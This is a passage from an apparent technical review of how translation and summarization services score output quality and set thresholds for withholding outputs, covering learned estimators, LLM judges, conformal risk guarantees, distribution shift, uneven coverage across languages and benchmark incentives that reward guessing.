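Several estimators, including COMET and CometKiwi, are trained on human ratings. CometKiwi, which was trained on ratings from earlier WMT competitions, takes the source and the translation together as input and produces a single score.

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer estimator, MetricX-25, built by a team at Google Translate. The team took Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that turns the averaged token vectors into a score. They first trained the model on ratings that mostly non-expert raters had given to WMT translations between 2015 and 2023. In a second stage, they added scores based on individual errors marked by professional translators, generally counting one point for a minor error and five for a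 major one.

WMT's data contain few examples of some serious failures, so the team also included artificial examples, such as translations that leave text out and fluent sentences unrelated to the source. The input also names the language variety, which should help the estimator detect when a translation uses Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic.

The team compared a version of MetricX-25 that sees only the source and the translation with one that sees a human reference. The measure is how often the estimator agrees with human raters about which of two translations is better, or that they are equally good:

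| Languages | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| English to Spanish | 69.4% | 69.3% |
| Japanese to Chinese | 57.2% | 58.2% |

Having a correct answer to compare against therefore made almost no difference. That is encouraging for live services, which don't have one, but neither version is very accurate on single translations. MetricX-25 was much better at ranking whole systems, where errors in individual scores partly cancel out. A live service can't benefit from this because it has to decide about one translation at a time. The figures may also be slightly too high, since the team used the same data to choose the best version of the model.

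Dinh and Niehues point out that most other tasks have no comparable supply of ratings. This is one reason summarization services have to rely more on entailment scores and general-purpose language models.

### Asking a language model for a score

GEMBA is a prompt that gives a language model the source and the translation and asks for a score from 0 to 100. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) tested whether such scores can direct scarce experts to the worst translations. Three language models translated 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Few people can read Pali well enough to check a translation. An estimated 2.9% of the translations contained a major error, such as a reversed negation or missing essential content.

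Metzger compared GEMBA with several other signals:

- Source novelty is high if a passage has rare words, few stock phrases and few similar passages in the canon.
- Peer distance measures how far a translation's embedding is from the average of the other two models' translations of the same passage.
- Back-translation has a language model translate the English into Pali again and measures how much of the original wording survives.

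To test them, he drew a sample of 3,000 translations that included many risky ones. Three strong models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for errors using a published human translation. The same models produced one set of GEMBA scores without seeing the human translation. For the other set, he used models about as strong as the translators and did not let any of them score its own work. The table shows how well each signal separated translations with major errors from the rest, and how many of those errors an expert would find by reviewing the most suspicious fifth of the sample.

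| Signal | AUROC | Major errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Source novelty and peer distance | 0.820 | 71.0% |
| Back-translation | 0.824 | 67.1% |
| GEMBA, models like the translators | 0.885 | 79.2% |
| GEMBA, stronger models | 0.970 | 94.7% |

With the stronger models, an expert who reviewed only a tenth of the sample would catch 81.6% of the major errors. More than half of the translations in that tenth would contain a major error.

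The models that produced the scores also determined what counted as an error. They may share blind spots, which would make the figures too high. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore labelled 500 translations himself. The AUROC measured against his labels fell from 0.970 to 0.924 for the stronger models and from 0.885 to 0.789 for the weaker ones.

He also reports that the top tenth of these 500 contained only 47.3% of the major errors, but that figure exaggerates the drop. He had chosen the 500 to include many difficult cases, and 91 of them had major errors. The top tenth is only 50 cases, so it could contain at most 55% of those 91, and GEMBA came close to that limit. The AUROC values are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that the method works well, though less well than it first appeared. The evidence is still limited because it rests on a single expert's judgement of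 religious texts that have many defensible translations.

Adding source novelty to the stronger models' scores made them worse. An equal mix of the two lowered the AUROC from 0.970 to 0.926. Ren and colleagues did improve perplexity by adding distance, but perplexity is a much weaker signal than these models' scores. Information about the source helps when little is known about the output, but knowing that the source was difficult adds little once a capable model has read the translation.

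The method takes three extra model calls per translation, which may be fine for a Buddhist canon but would be expensive for a large public service. Its accuracy also depends on judges stronger than the translator, and a provider that already translates with the best available model has no stronger one to use. The models could still judge one another, or a model could judge its own work. In Dinh and Niehues' tests, self-assessment had a correlation with quality of 0.293 for Tower and 0.093 for OLMo, but both models are far smaller than current commercial ones.

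### Marking the errors

A score of 70 doesn't identify the errors in a translation, so some estimators mark the words that contain errors and label each error as minor or major. Researchers compare these marks with those of human annotators by measuring precision, the share of the estimator's marks that match a human mark, and recall, the share of human marks that the estimator found. F1 combines the two and ranges from 0 to 1.

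Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, gave four language models the same instructions as professional annotators. They used English-German and Chinese-English translations that people had annotated three times, so they could also measure how well the annotators agreed with one another. These are the F1 values for marks that overlap by at least one character:

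| Error type | Between people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Major error | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Minor error | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

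Professional annotators often disagree about where the errors are, which limits how well any estimator can do on this test. Three of the four models came fairly close to the human level on major errors, which a service would probably care about most. Omissions are a bigger concern because, except for Gemini, the models agreed with people about them far less than people agreed with one another.

Current models can also mark too much text as wrong. Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Fine-Grained Translation Quality Estimation in LRMs*, tested how well GPT-5.5 finds errors in Chinese-English translations. It marked 71% of the text that annotators had marked as wrong, but only 12% of the text it marked matched the annotators' marks. Some of the rest may have been real errors that the annotators missed, but a service that withheld every translation with a mark would presumably withhold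 many good ones.

Dang and colleagues then trained a model with only 4 billion parameters for the task. They had it split each translation into short units, look for errors in one unit at a time and judge how serious each error was. The model had a precision of 24% and a recall of 37%, for an F1 of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for GPT-5.5. Before this training, the small model missed an error in a translation that mentioned China's currency instead of Singapore's. The sentence was fluent, so the mistake could not be detected from the English alone.

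It is unclear how far such estimators are from human performance. Two papers cite results from WMT's 2025 evaluation task, the main competition for translation estimators. According to Almaghout and colleagues, the best automatic systems reached an F1 of 9 to 13% for marking errors, compared with 47% for people. Dang and colleagues put the agreement between people at 12 to 35% for widely used languages. The papers may refer to different language pairs or calculations. By Dang and colleagues' figures, the best systems are not far behind people, but mainly because people agree so little with each other.

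### Estimators on unfamiliar text

A trained estimator also learns from particular kinds of text, so text that misleads a translator may mislead the estimator too. CometKiwi was trained on WMT data, and Dinh and Niehues found that its average correlation with human ratings fell from 0.377 on WMT translations to 0.206 on biomedical ones for the same four language pairs. The biomedical translations don't seem to have been harder to judge in general, because the correlation for Tower's Sigmoid Head rose from 0.217 to 0.343. The Sigmoid Head learns from ordinary training text instead of ratings, so it may depend less on the kinds of text that WMT selects.

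The biomedical test set comes from *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, a 2024 paper by Vilém Zouhar and colleagues. A provider that used CometKiwi to screen translated medical letters because of its results at WMT would be trusting it too much.

The translation system can also be unfamiliar. Most ratings from past competitions are of older systems, and language models make different mistakes. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) studied this in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, using about 6,000 English sentences from Wikipedia. Four specialised translation models and two language models produced nine French versions of each sentence. Two people then chose a version and corrected it, borrowing from the others where that helped. The corrected text served as the reference.

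CometKiwi's scores correlated more closely with the final quality of translations by specialised models (average Kendall's tau of 0.49) than by language models (0.43). Tau was 0.53 for OPUS-MT, one of the weakest specialised models, but only 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, the best system. DeepSeek-R1 needed by far the fewest corrections, yet it ranked only fifth on average by CometKiwi score. The two people could see CometKiwi's score for each version while they worked, and they often overrode it.

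Marmonier and colleagues suspect that estimators lack the factual knowledge to judge specialist terms. But if nearly all of a system's translations are good, there is little to rank, and even a reliable estimator will show a weaker correlation, which may explain part of the difference. For abstention, ordering good translations matters less than finding the few dangerous ones, which the study doesn't measure separately.

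The study also shows that how well an estimator appears to work can depend on how researchers measure quality. The study used COMET, which compares a translation with the corrected text, and the edit rate, the number of changes people made relative to the length of the text. Longer sentences had clearly lower COMET scores (tau between −0.26 and −0.33) but needed hardly any more editing for their length. COMET may simply have learned to give long sentences lower scores. CometKiwi is built on the same kind of model and learned from similar ratings, so the two probably share such biases and agree more often than they should.

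Quality estimates are also less reliable for unfamiliar languages. In a small experiment that he did not pursue, Metzger found that a reduced version of CometKiwi ranked the Pali translations almost at random. Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, citing WMT's 2025 results, that language models' quality estimates match human ratings much less closely for languages with little text. Malayalam has tens of millions of speakers, but there were no public ratings of English-Malayalam translations before they collected 5,000. In one of their examples, the English says that a new tax will make air-conditioned and first-class train travel slightly more expensive, but the translation says that train tickets in general will cost slightly more. The translation reads naturally, so an estimator trained on little Malayalam could easily rate it highly.

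A provider can't tell from published results which confidence score will work best on its own users' texts. It can use LM-Polygraph, an open-source library for language models, to compute many of these scores for the same outputs. To choose between them, it also needs people to rate a sample of those outputs, including some in the languages and subjects where it expects problems.

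## How is the threshold for withholding set, and what does it guarantee?

The provider chooses a threshold, and the service withholds any output whose confidence score doesn't pass it. A stricter threshold lets fewer errors through but hides more good outputs. Providers can set the threshold by weighing the harm of showing an error against the harm of hiding a good output, or they can choose an error rate they are willing to tolerate and show as many outputs as it allows. Both approaches rely on outputs that people have already rated, so both can fail when users start to send different kinds of input.

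### Coverage and selective risk

Suppose a service receives N requests and shows the outputs for a set A of them, which contains |A| outputs. Let eᵢ be 1 if output i is bad and 0 if it is good. Then:

coverage = |A| / N

selective risk = (sum of eᵢ over the outputs in A) / |A|

Coverage (the share of questions a system answers) and selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong) are only informative together. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical systems. The first is cautious and answers only 5% of questions, but gets 99% of those right. The second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The cautious system gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it also gives correct answers to only 4.95%, compared with 72%. Neither comparison shows which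 system is better at detecting its own errors, because the second system might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison looks at the selective risk of both systems at the same coverage.

### Weighing the costs

How much coverage a provider should give up depends on what each mistake costs. Chow's rule, which he developed for character recognition, settles this for one output at a time. Let p be the probability that an output is bad, c the cost of showing a bad output, and a the cost of withholding an output, whether it is good or bad. Showing a good output costs nothing. The expected cost of showing the output is then p × c, and the cost of withholding it is a. Showing it is cheaper if p × c < a, or in other words if

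p < a / c

If a wrong summary does 20 times as much harm as a missing one (c = 20a), the service should show only outputs that are less than 5% likely to be bad. For a restaurant menu, c might be 2a, which gives a limit of 50%, while for dosage instructions it might be 1,000a, which gives a limit of 0.1%. A rate that low is difficult to check, because a provider would need about 3,000 rated outputs with no errors to be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of similar outputs are bad.

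The rule needs a probability, but most confidence scores are not probabilities. For example, you can't tell from a perplexity of 1.4 how likely an output is to be bad. The provider can estimate that probability by having people rate past outputs with a perplexity near 1.4.

Chow's rule also limits the risk of each output rather than the average risk. If a service shows only outputs that are less than 5% likely to be bad, its selective risk will be below 5%, because many of those outputs are much safer than that. A service that aims only for an average of 5% could show some outputs that are 20% likely to be bad, if enough safe ones balance them. If c = 20a, it would do better to withhold the risky ones.

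### A service with 10,000 requests

A hypothetical service receives 10,000 requests, and its model writes 800 bad outputs. The service withholds the 2,000 outputs with the worst scores, and 480 of these are bad. Users see the other 8,000 outputs, 320 of them bad, so the selective risk falls from 8% to 4%. Users also lose 1,520 good outputs, about three quarters of those withheld.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how large c is relative to a. If c = 20a, showing everything gives a total loss of 800 × 20a = 16,000a, and withholding the doubtful fifth reduces it to 320 × 20a + 2,000a = 8,400a. If c were only 4a, withholding would give a slightly larger loss (3,280a) than showing everything (3,200a).

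Now suppose that users begin to send different texts. The model writes 2,000 bad outputs for every 10,000 requests, and the score has become worse at finding them. The service still withholds the worst-scored fifth:

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 800 | 2,000 |
| Outputs withheld | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Bad outputs withheld | 480 | 800 |
| Good outputs withheld | 1,520 | 1,200 |
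| Bad outputs shown | 320 | 1,200 |
| Selective risk | 4% | 15% |

The service withholds more bad outputs than before, yet the selective risk almost quadruples. Most of the increase comes from the larger number of bad outputs, which would have raised the selective risk to 10% even if the service had still withheld 60% of them. The weaker score adds the other five percentage points.

This service always withholds a fifth of its outputs. If it used a fixed score as its threshold instead, it would withhold more when unfamiliar texts got worse scores, which would limit the damage. But scores can stay the same or even improve on unfamiliar text, as perplexity did for several collections that Ren and colleagues had translated, and then a fixed threshold gives no extra protection.

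### Quality at every possible threshold

A quality-abstention curve shows how each threshold would affect a set of rated outputs. To draw one, the provider sorts the outputs by score, removes the worst-scored 1%, then 2% and so on, and plots the average quality of what remains. The line rises early if the score is good, because the bad outputs are removed first, and stays roughly flat if the score is useless.

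Ren and colleagues drew these curves for summaries, using human ratings, and for translations, using BLEURT. In both cases, combining perplexity with relative distance gave the highest quality at almost every abstention rate. For translation, the combination did marginally better than the reference-free version of COMET. When they used a single score for translation, perplexity was better than distance at abstention rates below about 65%, and distance was better above that. Few providers would withhold two thirds of their translations, so perplexity is the more useful single score in practice.

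They also counted how many texts of each kind remained at each abstention rate. Using the combined score, the system withheld summaries of Reddit stories and chats first. It withheld very few summaries of BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles until it had withheld about 30% of all summaries, and it kept BBC summaries longest. If the four kinds of text were equally common, a service that withheld 30% of its summaries this way would withhold about 60% of its summaries of Reddit stories and chats. For translation, the system withheld the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles first, and the legal texts, which the model had translated best, were among the last it withheld.

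The curve can rise even if the score doesn't separate good summaries from bad ones within a single kind of text. Based on the averages for the four kinds of text, removing every summary of a Reddit story or chat, good or bad, would raise the average human rating from 0.54 to 0.66. A service that refused all chats and forum posts would produce a curve that rises almost as steeply. An average can also hide rare but serious errors, so a provider that cares mainly about dangerous mistakes should plot the share of outputs that contain one.

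### From rated examples to a guarantee

A provider could use such a curve to choose the most lenient threshold at which no more than 5% of the rated outputs it would show are bad. But with few rated outputs, a threshold may meet this limit only by luck. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version of this approach in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. It sometimes exceeded the target error rate when there were few rated examples.

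They used conformal methods to add a safety margin. These statistical methods turn a set of rated examples, called the calibration set, into a guarantee about future examples. They don't require the confidence score to be accurate or assume anything about how the model works. To set a threshold for a target rate α, a provider would do the following:

1. Collect n requests and have people rate the model's output for each one as good or bad.
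2. Compute the confidence score of every output.
3. For each possible threshold, count the bad outputs that the service would have shown. Call this number k.
4. Choose the most lenient threshold for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 rated outputs and a target of 5%, the service may show up to 49 bad ones. With only ten rated outputs, the bound is 1/11, or about 9%, even if the threshold shows no bad ones, so the provider can meet the target only by withholding everything.

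The extra 1 stands for the next request, whose outcome nobody knows yet. If the provider knew that outcome, it could choose a threshold that kept the error rate on all n + 1 examples at or below α. Since the new example is no different in kind from the others, the expected error on it would also be at most α. Without knowing the outcome, the provider assumes that the new output is bad and that the service shows it. This can only make the threshold stricter, so the expected error is still at most α.

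The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it limits the bad outputs shown as a share of all requests, not as a share of the outputs users see. A provider could meet such a limit by withholding outputs at random. In the service with 10,000 requests, randomly withholding half would reduce the bad outputs shown from 8% to about 4% of all requests, but 8% of the outputs users saw would still be bad. If users see outputs for only 20% of requests, a limit of 5% of all requests allows a quarter of those outputs to be bad.

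The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. The provider has just one, and the true rate with that set may exceed the target. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derive a limit on the true rate that holds with a chosen probability. For 999 rated outputs and a target of 5%, their formula gives a 95% probability that the true rate is no higher than about 8.8%.

They tested the method on question answering with Google's Gemini Pro. One dataset contained questions about when a person could have gone somewhere, given a list of their other activities. They compared two confidence scores on it, using 3,200 calibration questions and a target of at most 10% wrong answers among all questions. The first score was based on how many of ten other sampled answers agreed with the original answer. With this score, the system withheld 11.7% of its answers and answered 8.2% of all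 questions wrongly. The second score was the probability of the answer. With this score, the system withheld 21.9% of its answers and answered 8.4% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers were about 11% of the answers it showed, but the system still met its target because the target is a share of all questions, including those whose answers were withheld.

### Limiting the errors that users see

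Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, limit the selective risk itself. The provider chooses a maximum risk ε and a failure probability δ, and the method finds a threshold such that

P(selective risk ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

If the limit on selective risk and the allowed chance of exceeding it are both 5%, and the provider repeated the calibration many times with new data, at least 95% of the resulting thresholds would have a true selective risk of 5% or less.

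Any such guarantee depends on what counts as an error. Lee and colleagues count an answer as correct if it implies the reference answer, because requiring an exact match would reject many correct answers and make the threshold far too strict. To reduce the need for human labels, they also developed a version in which an entailment model labels some of the answers, with a limit on the resulting labelling errors. Their test is reasonable for question answering, which they studied, but would be less suitable for summaries, because a summary can imply everything in the reference and still contain an invented detail, such as an appointment.

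A 2026 method limits the same risk in a simpler way. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, start with a list of K candidate thresholds, which the provider draws up before looking at the ratings. For each candidate, they count the m calibration outputs that the service would show and the k bad ones among them. They then calculate an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true selective risk is unlikely to exceed. A simple version is Hoeffding's bound:

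k / m + √(ln(K / δ) / (2m))

The provider chooses the most lenient threshold whose bound is no higher than the target. If none qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable with this model, score and calibration set. The K in the formula corrects for the number of candidate thresholds, because trying more of them makes it more likely that one looks safe by chance.

Suppose people rate 1,000 of the original service's outputs, and a threshold would show 800 of them, 32 of which are bad. The observed selective risk is 4%. With δ at 5% and just one candidate threshold, Hoeffding's bound is 8.3%. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is 5.3%, still too high for a target of 5%. With 20 candidates, it rises to just over 6%. With 10,000 ratings, the same proportions and one candidate, it falls to 4.4%, so the provider can use the threshold.

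Dong and Shinnou tested the method on two question-answering datasets with seven language models, using semantic entropy as the score. They repeated each calibration 100 times with different random splits of the data. These are some of the results for trivia questions with the Clopper-Pearson bound:

| Model | Errors without abstention | Coverage, 10% target | Coverage, 5% target | Calibrations without a threshold, 5% target |
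|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 99.9% | 62.1% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 93.7% | 71.6% | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 89.1% | 56.7% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 51.7% | 23.8% | 34 |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 56.7% | 29.9% | 99 |

A more accurate model usually allows higher coverage, but coverage also depends on how well the model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2.5 14B made fewer errors than Llama 3.1 8B but had lower coverage at the 5% target, presumably because its scores did this less well. Vicuna 7B could almost never meet the 5% target.

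Whenever all 100 calibrations found a threshold, the average error rate among the answers shown was below the target. The average exceeded the target in a few cases where most calibrations found no threshold. For Vicuna 13B on the other dataset, for example, only 14 calibrations found a threshold for the 5% target, and their error rate averaged 5.5%. One possible reason is that the experiments did not apply the correction for the number of thresholds. Dong and Shinnou say they omitted it because they tested the thresholds in a fixed order, which can make the correction unnecessary. But that approach normally requires stopping at the first threshold that fails, and their published algorithm continues. A provider that wants the formal guarantee should keep the correction.

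None of these guarantees applies to an individual output or user. An overall selective risk of 5% could mean 1% on news and 25% on medical letters. Clumsy and dangerous errors also count the same unless the people who rate the calibration set distinguish between them.

### When the new inputs differ

All of these methods need the calibration examples and the live requests to be exchangeable, meaning that every possible order of them is equally probable. If the rated examples were shuffled together with the next request, no one could use the texts or their ratings to guess better than chance which one was new. This condition holds if all of them are independent random draws from the same traffic, but not if the provider rated news articles and users send chats.

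The worked example shows what happens when the assumption fails. Before the shift, the service's provider could collect 10,000 ratings and obtain a valid guarantee that the selective risk was below 5%. After the shift, the selective risk is 15%, and the guarantee no longer applies because it was calculated for texts that users have stopped sending.

Other changes can also break the assumption. If the provider rents its model from another company, an update to the model changes the outputs, so the old ratings no longer apply. Users whose text the service refuses might also reword it and try again until an output passes. Although Dong and Shinnou state their result for exchangeable data, their proof requires the examples to be independent. A provider would learn much less from a hundred near-identical letters from one company than from a hundred unrelated ones.

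Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, measured how accuracy at the same confidence score can differ between datasets. They trained BERT, a small language model by current standards, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages from a dataset called SQuAD, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset. When the model assigned its answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was correct about 80% of the time for SQuAD but only 45% of the time for questions from the other dataset.

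Answers with the same score were therefore wrong 20% of the time on SQuAD questions and 55% of the time on the others. If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a missing one, the system should, under Chow's rule, withhold any answer with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. At a score of 0.6, it should show its answers to SQuAD questions and withhold its answers to the others, which no single threshold on this score can do.

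### Calibrating on mixed and recent text

The obvious response is to include more kinds of text in the calibration set. Kamath and colleagues did something similar by training a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether an answer is correct from the lengths of the passage and the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from one other dataset, then tested it on a mix of SQuAD and a third dataset that was not in its training data.

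With BERT's own probability as the score, the system could answer 48% of the questions with 80% of its answers correct. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD raised this coverage to 54%, and the one trained on the mixture raised it to 56%. At 90% accuracy, coverage was 21%, 27% and 29%, respectively. A score that ranked every answer perfectly would have reached 75% coverage at 80% accuracy and 67% at 90% accuracy. The gains were larger when the two unfamiliar datasets resembled each other. The calibrator had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from a single source, because the main problem with BERT's probabilities was that they were not comparable between sources.

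The calibrator also accepted some answers to unfamiliar questions. BERT still answered between 40% and 48% of the questions correctly in four of the five other datasets, so withholding every answer there would have discarded many correct ones.

This is good evidence that mixed examples help a score rank answers on new text, but it doesn't show that a threshold chosen in advance would keep errors at the promised rate on that text. Kamath and colleagues reported the highest coverage possible at 80% accuracy on the test questions, and a provider could find that figure only if it already knew which answers were right.

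A provider can get closer to the assumption by calibrating on a random sample of its own recent traffic. People have to rate the sampled outputs, which takes time and may require permission to read private documents. The sample needs to include withheld outputs, because without them the provider could discover that its threshold is too lenient but not that it is too strict. By the time the ratings are ready, the traffic may have changed again. If the sample contains enough of a new kind of text, it may be better to train the model on it than to use it for calibration. When Kamath and colleagues used examples from the unfamiliar test dataset, training BERT on them worked better than training the calibrator on them.

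### Reweighting and monitoring

If the provider knows how the mix of texts has changed, reweighting takes less work. Suppose that with its current threshold it would show 900 news summaries from its calibration set, 2% of them bad, and 100 chat summaries, 20% of them bad. The selective risk in this set is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If 30% of the summaries it shows to users are of chats, each chat in the calibration set should count three times as much (0.3 / 0.1) and each news article 0.78 times as much (0.7 / 0.9). The estimate then rises to 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%, and the provider can see that it needs a stricter threshold.

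The new estimate is less certain because it relies heavily on only 100 chats. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted examples give about as much precision as 690 unweighted ones. Reweighting also assumes that chats in live use are as difficult as those in the calibration set. It can't help with a kind of text that the calibration set doesn't contain, because there are no examples to reweight.

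A provider can watch for such surprises without any ratings by tracking scores and distances from the calibration texts. A sudden change in either would be a warning. If the provider uses a fixed score as the threshold, it can also track the abstention rate. A service that always withholds the worst fifth can't use this signal, because its abstention rate never changes.

To catch a shift that leaves the scores unchanged, people need to rate a random sample of the outputs that users see. In the worked service, a sample of 200 would contain about 8 bad outputs before the shift and about 30 after it, a difference that is hard to miss. But if the selective risk rose only from 4% to 5%, the expected number would go from 8 to 10, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Monitoring also detects a shift only after users have seen the resulting errors.

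### Unequal coverage

A threshold can meet its target overall and still serve some users badly. The abstention experiments by Ren and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues, and Dong and Shinnou used English text or translation from English into French, so they do not measure how coverage differs between languages. The closest measurement comes from the summarization test, which shows how quickly each kind of text disappeared as more summaries were withheld. People who wanted summaries of chats would have lost them long before readers of BBC news did.

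The original worked service could easily have the same problem with languages. Suppose that 9,000 of its requests are in a widely used language and 1,000 are in a language with little text online. One threshold for both might produce these results:

| | Widely used language | Language with little text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Bad outputs | 540 | 260 | 800 |
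| Outputs withheld | 1,350 | 650 | 2,000 |
| Bad outputs withheld | 270 | 210 | 480 |
| Coverage | 85% | 35% | 80% |
| Selective risk | 3.5% | 14.3% | 4% |

The overall figures are the same as before, but people who use the smaller language get an output only about a third of the time, and about one in seven of those outputs is bad. The service also withholds 59% of the good outputs in their language, compared with 13% in the other language.

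Low coverage is justified if the outputs are bad. Here, the model makes more errors in the smaller language, but that explains only part of the gap in coverage. Many good outputs also get low scores, which may happen if the estimator was trained on few ratings in that language. A provider can tell the two causes apart only by having people rate outputs in each language, including withheld ones.

The overall selective risk also depends on the mix of languages. If the smaller language grew from 10% to 40% of requests and nothing changed within each language, the overall selective risk would rise from 4% to 5.8%.

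Separate thresholds solve that problem. If the provider calibrates each language on its own examples, a change in the mix doesn't affect the guarantee for either one. But a random sample of 1,000 outputs would include only about 100 in the smaller language, and the current threshold would show about 35 of them. If five of those were bad, the Clopper-Pearson bound would be about 28%, too high to certify any useful target. The provider would have to collect more ratings for that language, and qualified raters may be hard to find.

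With separate thresholds, the provider also has to choose between equal risk and equal coverage. To bring the selective risk in the smaller language down to 4%, it would probably have to withhold more than 65% of the outputs. To give both languages 80% coverage, it could withhold only 200 of the smaller language's 1,000 outputs. Since 260 of the 1,000 are bad, at least 60 bad outputs would reach users even if the score separated good from bad perfectly, for a selective risk of at least 7.5%. The provider can't achieve both aims by moving thresholds and would need a model that makes fewer errors in that language.

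## Should the model itself decide when to decline?

A threshold on a confidence score works outside the model, after the model has written its summary or translation. A provider could instead train or instruct the model to decline when it is likely to fail, with a reply such as "I can't translate this reliably." That would be simpler to run, since it needs no estimator or threshold, and the model could also tell the user what is wrong with the text.

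Most of the evidence on how well models decide when to decline comes from question answering. None of the studies below set out to measure how often models decline to summarize or translate, so we have to judge which results apply to these tasks. Unlike a question, which may have no answer, almost any text has a correct summary and a correct translation. Doubt about them usually concerns a detail, such as a date or a garbled line, and a model that declined the whole task would also withhold the parts that aren't in doubt. The most relevant results are for questions about a passage in the prompt, because there, as in summarization, the model has to avoid writing something that the passage doesn't support. Results for questions that a model answers from memory are weaker evidence.

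### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that models guess because developers optimize them for tests that reward guessing. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 points for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing then scores higher on average than declining, even if the model has only a 1% chance of being right. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. Supplying documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn a point when the documents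 lack the answer.

Their list contains no summarization or translation benchmarks, but ROUGE has the same effect. An empty summary shares no words with the reference and scores 0, while any summary that shares even one word scores higher.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. The test states a confidence level t and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if its expected score is above 0:

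p × 1 − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

p > t

The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The 2025 version of the paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) With the 9-point penalty, a model 80% likely to be right would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while one 95% likely to be right would gain half a point. This is equivalent to Chow's rule with a limit of 1 − t on the probability of an error.

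Some school exams have long subtracted points for wrong answers, and some hallucination tests do too. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state t, so that one model can do well at every value of t by adjusting how cautious it is. They also want the penalty to apply in the established benchmarks that developers compete on, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

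### Limits of the penalty rule

The rule suits short answers better than long texts. Kalai and colleagues count a response as wrong if it contains at least one falsehood, though they acknowledge that degrees of error would make more sense for open-ended writing. If a summary makes 30 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. At t = 0.75, the model should decline to write this summary, even though it would contain fewer than one wrong claim on average. The rule also penalizes a clumsily written date as heavily as a fatal error in a dose. Kalai and colleagues note that an ideal penalty would reflect the real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the application and the user.

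A later experiment raises doubts about whether models respond to such incentives as the algebra predicts. Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, which trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for declining. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r) / 2. Raising r from −0.5 to 0.5 raises this threshold from 25% to 75%, so a model trained with the higher value should answer fewer questions.

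In practice, changing r hardly affected coverage. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5 7B answered 73.9% with r = −0.5, 72.7% with r = 0 and 72.7% with r = 0.5. Coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three datasets. In another series of training runs, coverage dropped suddenly from almost full when r rose from −1 to −0.9, even though at −0.9 a model should decline only when its chance of being right is below 5%. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Xujun Che and others that attributes this to how training proceeds.

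This suggests that developers can't rely on a well-chosen penalty alone to make a model as cautious as they want. It doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, who proposed a way to score tests and wanted the prompt to state the penalty. TruthRL's prompt leaves out the penalty and only instructs the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain.

### Do models decline when they should?

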